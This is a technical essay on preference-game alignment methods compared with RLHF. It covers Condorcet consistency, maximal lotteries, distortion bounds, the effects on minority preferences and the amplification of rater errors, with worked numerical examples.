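A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. A method is Condorcet consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

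The Smith set extends this idea to cases with no Condorcet winner. If the running example had a fourth response, D, that lost to A, B and C, the Smith set would be A, B and C, and a Smith-consistent method would never output D.

A preference-matching policy gives each response in proportion to how many people favour it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means $\pi(y) \propto \exp(r(y))$. If three responses have rewards of log 5, log 3 and log 2, the policy gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. People choose the first over the second 62.5% of the time, the same 5-to-3 ratio. Shi and colleagues take this standard from Xiao and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that a model shouldn't ignore the minority when only 51% of raters prefer one of two responses. Nobody has settled how to define preference matching when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

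Preference matching conflicts with Condorcet consistency. The first response in this example is a Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent method returns it every time, while a preference-matching policy returns it half the time.

### Which payoffs respect majorities

Shi and colleagues prove that the game with payoff $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$ is Condorcet consistent exactly when

$$\Psi(t) \geq \Psi(\tfrac12) \;\text{ for } t \geq \tfrac12, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \;\text{ for } t < \tfrac12$$

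If Ψ meets the condition, the first player can get a payoff of at least Ψ(1/2) by always giving the Condorcet winner, whatever the opponent does. If the first player sometimes gives another response, an opponent who always gives the Condorcet winner can keep the first player's payoff below Ψ(1/2). Always giving the Condorcet winner is therefore the only optimal policy. Conversely, games with only two responses are enough to show that no Ψ that breaks the condition guarantees this.

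Whether a response is the Condorcet winner depends only on whether it beats each alternative more than half the time. Even if a preference model gets the size of every majority wrong, the equilibrium will still be the Condorcet winner as long as the model correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in each pair. But this also means that a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one.

Stronger properties need stronger conditions. For any Ψ that is Condorcet consistent and continuous at 1/2, the equilibrium always mixes responses in the absence of a Condorcet winner exactly when $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) \geq 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for every $t$. Smith consistency requires equality, which makes the game symmetric. Applying the conditions to a few functions gives:

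| Payoff Ψ(t) | Gives the Condorcet winner | Always mixes if there is none | Stays in the Smith set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ or $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $t^2$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $\sqrt t$ | Yes | No | No |

Using the square root of the win probability as the payoff fails because it favours consistent narrow losses over a mix of wins and losses. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which the better one always wins, and a fourth, D, loses to each of them 55% of the time. D earns $\sqrt{0.45}$, about 0.67, against any of the three. If the opponent mixes the three evenly, each of them earns only 0.57 on average, because it earns 0.71 against itself, 1 against the response it beats and 0 against the one it loses to. D is therefore the best reply, and the opponent can't lower D's payoff by changing strategy. Always answering D is an equilibrium policy, although D loses to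 every other response.

Squaring has the opposite bias. Suppose there are two such cycles, and each response in the first beats each response in the second 55% of the time. An equilibrium policy then gives about 35% of its probability to the second cycle. Shi and colleagues use games of these two kinds to prove that their conditions are necessary.

A symmetric payoff keeps the equilibrium in the Smith set. Suppose a policy gives some probability to responses outside the set. If it also gives some to responses inside, a rival policy can copy only that part and rescale its probabilities to sum to one. The rival ties on average with the part it copied and beats the rest, so the original policy earns less than a tie and can't be an equilibrium. If the original policy gives no probability to responses inside the set, any response in the set beats it.

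This argument holds only if the preference model is antisymmetric. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use, including the one Munos and colleagues trained, aren't guaranteed to be. Averaging the model's predictions over both orders of the two responses would fix the problem, but it requires a second call to the model.

### Why no smooth payoff matches preferences

Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth function Ψ can make the equilibrium match preferences. Their theorem covers payoffs that depend only on the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities, with one constant payoff $C$ when both players give the same response. Under Bradley-Terry, this ratio equals the odds of winning, so the theorem covers every smooth function of the win rate. To count as a match, the same function must make the target the only equilibrium policy for every target policy and any number of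 responses.

Let the target probabilities be $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, all positive, and let $f(\pi_i/\pi_j)$ be the first player's payoff for response $i$ against response $j$. If the target is the only equilibrium policy, the first player must earn the same amount $v$ against every response:

$$C\pi_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \pi_i\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}\right) = v \qquad\text{for every } j$$

Now move a little probability from one response to another. The new target must satisfy the same equations with the same $f$. Comparing the old and new equations as the change shrinks to zero eventually gives $f(x) + x f'(x) = \text{constant}$, whose solutions are $f(x) = a + b/x$. Substituting this back into the left side gives

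$$a + \big(C + (n-1)b - a\big)\,\pi_j$$

This can be equal for all $j$ only if $a = C + (n-1)b$. Since $f$ can't depend on $n$, $b$ must be zero. But then every payoff equals $C$, so every policy is an equilibrium, not just the target.

A payoff that depends on $n$, the number of possible responses, can match preferences. One such payoff is $-\pi_j/\pi_i$ for different responses and $n-1$ for identical ones. For text of 100 tokens, $n$ would be about $10^{470}$, and a player would receive the payoff of $n-1$ only when both players happened to write the same text.

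The theorem doesn't cover functions that are continuous but not smooth, or the KL penalty, which can change the answer. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds payoffs make the regularised equilibrium the same as the RLHF policy, which is the matching policy when the reference model is uniform and τ = 1. Win-rate payoffs don't have this property, because the τ needed for matching depends on the preference. With two responses and a uniform reference, it is 0.25 for a 51% preference and 0.18 for a 90% preference. In any case, a uniform reference model for text would give nearly all its probability to nonsense, and with an ordinary one the equilibrium also reflects that model's probabilities.

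### When the equilibrium gives more than one answer

The equilibrium of the original game can still preserve some diversity by randomizing over responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that if no two responses tie, an equilibrium policy can give a single answer only if that answer is a Condorcet winner. It also shows that a reward function can match the majority's ranking of every pair if and only if there are no preference cycles, and that any cycle implies a cycle of three.

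How often do these cases arise? Liu and colleagues model $m$ raters, at least three, who each rank $n$ responses. Every response has a positive weight. A rater draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, draws a second choice from the remaining responses, and so on. If the weights stay between two fixed positive numbers, then

$$\Pr(\text{cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}, \qquad \Pr(\text{Condorcet winner}) \approx n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

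where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that don't depend on $n$, and the second formula ignores constants and logarithms. With three raters, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so having 100 times as many responses makes one about ten times less likely. With many raters, it falls nearly as $1/n$. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium will almost certainly mix, whereas fully optimised RLHF tends to collapse to one answer.

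This conclusion depends on keeping the number of raters fixed while the number of responses grows. In Liu and colleagues' model, a randomly chosen rater prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where the λs are the weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model, so the population's preferences contain no cycles, and if one response has the largest weight, it is the Condorcet winner. The cycles come from asking a small panel. A preference model that accurately estimated the population's preferences would have no cycles, and its equilibrium would also put all its probability on one response. They leave open what happens when the numbers of raters and responses grow together.

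The simulation for three responses is more relevant to whole populations. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and about 6% of all the ways to divide a population among those rankings produce a cycle. This figure treats every division as equally likely, which may not be true of real opinions.

A mixed equilibrium can give zero probability to a response, even one in the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, A, B, C and D, where every win is by a two-thirds majority. A beats B, B beats C and D, C beats A and D, and D beats A. All four are in the Smith set, but the equilibrium gives A, B and C a third of the probability each and D none. D wins only 44% of comparisons with that mixture.

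### The equilibrium as a voting rule

The best argument for the equilibrium comes from voting theory. A lottery is a probability distribution over options, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats in expected votes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of the preference game is a maximal lottery if indifference counts as half a win. Raters usually have to pick one answer even when indifferent, but if they pick at random in those cases, the recorded choices lead to the same equilibrium. Some people tend to pick whichever answer they see first, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomising the order.

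Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of fairness conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies versions of these conditions.

Reward-based training corresponds to a different rule, the Borda count, when the data compare all pairs equally often. Under this rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. In the five-person example, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model scores red highest even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would win under both rules.

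Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons for each case. With RLHF, the model almost always answered red when green was an option and blue when it wasn't, while with SPO it answered blue in both cases. When three equal groups had cyclic preferences, the model gave each colour about a third of the time with SPO and converged on green with RLHF. These runs confirm that the theory works in a neural network, but they used one prompt with three possible answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended text.

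Maximal lotteries also keep a response's total probability the same when duplicates of it are added, which matters for text because any answer can be reworded in many ways. Suppose we add three rewordings of A to the running example, and people treat them exactly like A. The equilibrium still gives A and its copies a total probability of 0.4. But the copies change the average payoffs, so C replaces A as the response with the highest average.

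The protection against irrelevant options is narrower than one might infer from the colour experiment. Removing an option that the equilibrium never uses leaves the policy in equilibrium, but removing one that it does use can change the relative frequencies of the others. In the running example, the equilibrium gives A and C equally often, but without B it always gives C.

### Average welfare in the worst case

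Comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss in average utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's policy. In their model, each user has their own utility $u$, between 0 and 1, and picks $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(y')))$. A larger $\beta$ makes choices follow utility more consistently.

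The equilibrium's distortion is provably at most $(\tfrac12 + o(1))\beta$, where the $o(1)$ term vanishes as β grows, and no method can guarantee better. RLHF does worse even without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, and exponentially worse with one. Its distortion is unbounded if the compared responses aren't independent draws from one distribution. These results leave open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from the reference model, which is a common way to collect comparisons.

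A two-answer example shows where the factor β/2 comes from. Let β be 10. Suppose 10% of users get a utility of 1 from answer R and nothing from S, while the other 90% get 0.023 from S and nothing from R. The first group nearly always picks R. The second group picks S only 56% of the time, but it is large enough that S wins 50.2% of all comparisons. The equilibrium policy therefore always answers S, which gives an average utility of 0.021. Always answering R would give 0.1, almost five times as much.

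The equilibrium therefore has the best guarantee available from comparisons alone, but the guarantee is weak. It also applies only to average utility, not to the utility of any particular group.

### What happens to minorities

When 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium policy gives that answer every time, and the other 49% never get the one they prefer. This happens even with perfect optimisation, because a policy that occasionally gave the minority's answer would lose more than half the time to one that never did. RLHF with a weak KL penalty has the same problem.

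An equilibrium model may not give most users their favourite answer. Suppose 45% of people rank X first, Z second and Y last, another 45% rank Y first, Z second and X last, and the remaining 10% rank Z first. Z beats both X and Y with 55% of the vote, so the equilibrium model always gives Z. A developer might welcome this as a compromise, but only 10% of users get their favourite answer.

Offering several answers could help a divided population, since each user could pick the one they like. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) argues that training towards an equilibrium can undermine this benefit. In the 51% example, three samples from the equilibrium policy are all the majority's answer, while three from a preference-matching policy include both answers 75% of the time. The preference game compares one answer with one rival answer, so a policy gains nothing from offering a second option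 that suits different people.

If disagreement comes from differences between users that the model can observe, a simpler remedy is to add the relevant information about the user to the prompt. The game has a separate solution for each prompt, so the model could then give different groups different answers, though the preference model would need the same information. In other cases, developers have to decide how to weigh the groups. Cai and colleagues review methods that combine the groups' utilities in a welfare function, and note that the results depend strongly on which function developers choose.

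### Mistakes in the judgements

The payoff records only what raters choose, so a solver cannot detect their mistakes. Some mistakes do little damage when there is enough data. Suppose raters answer at random in a fraction $\epsilon$ of comparisons, and $\epsilon$ is the same for every pair. Each win rate $P$ becomes $(1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon/2$, so every payoff shrinks by the same factor and the equilibrium of the unregularised game stays the same. In the regularised game, the random answers have the same effect as increasing τ to $\tau/(1-\epsilon)$.

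An equilibrium model can amplify rater errors that consistently favour one kind of answer. Suppose a question has a correct answer and a wrong one that sounds more convincing. If 40% of raters can check the facts and the other 60% choose the convincing answer, the wrong answer wins 60% of comparisons and the equilibrium policy gives it every time. Solving the game more accurately makes this worse, because a partly trained model would still give the correct answer sometimes.

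Maura-Rivero and colleagues question whether choices between pairs of sentences reveal what people prefer. They also note that an answer suitable for a comedy show may be inappropriate at work, so a judgement made without context may not apply where the model is used. If the raters don't represent the people who use the model, the equilibrium will reflect the wrong population's preferences. Raters may also misreport their preferences to influence the model, a problem that Cai and colleagues treat as a separate game among the raters.

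Testing the finished model against rivals wouldn't expose these errors if the same raters, or a preference model trained on their choices, did the judging. In the factual example, a model that gave the correct answer would lose 60% of the time.
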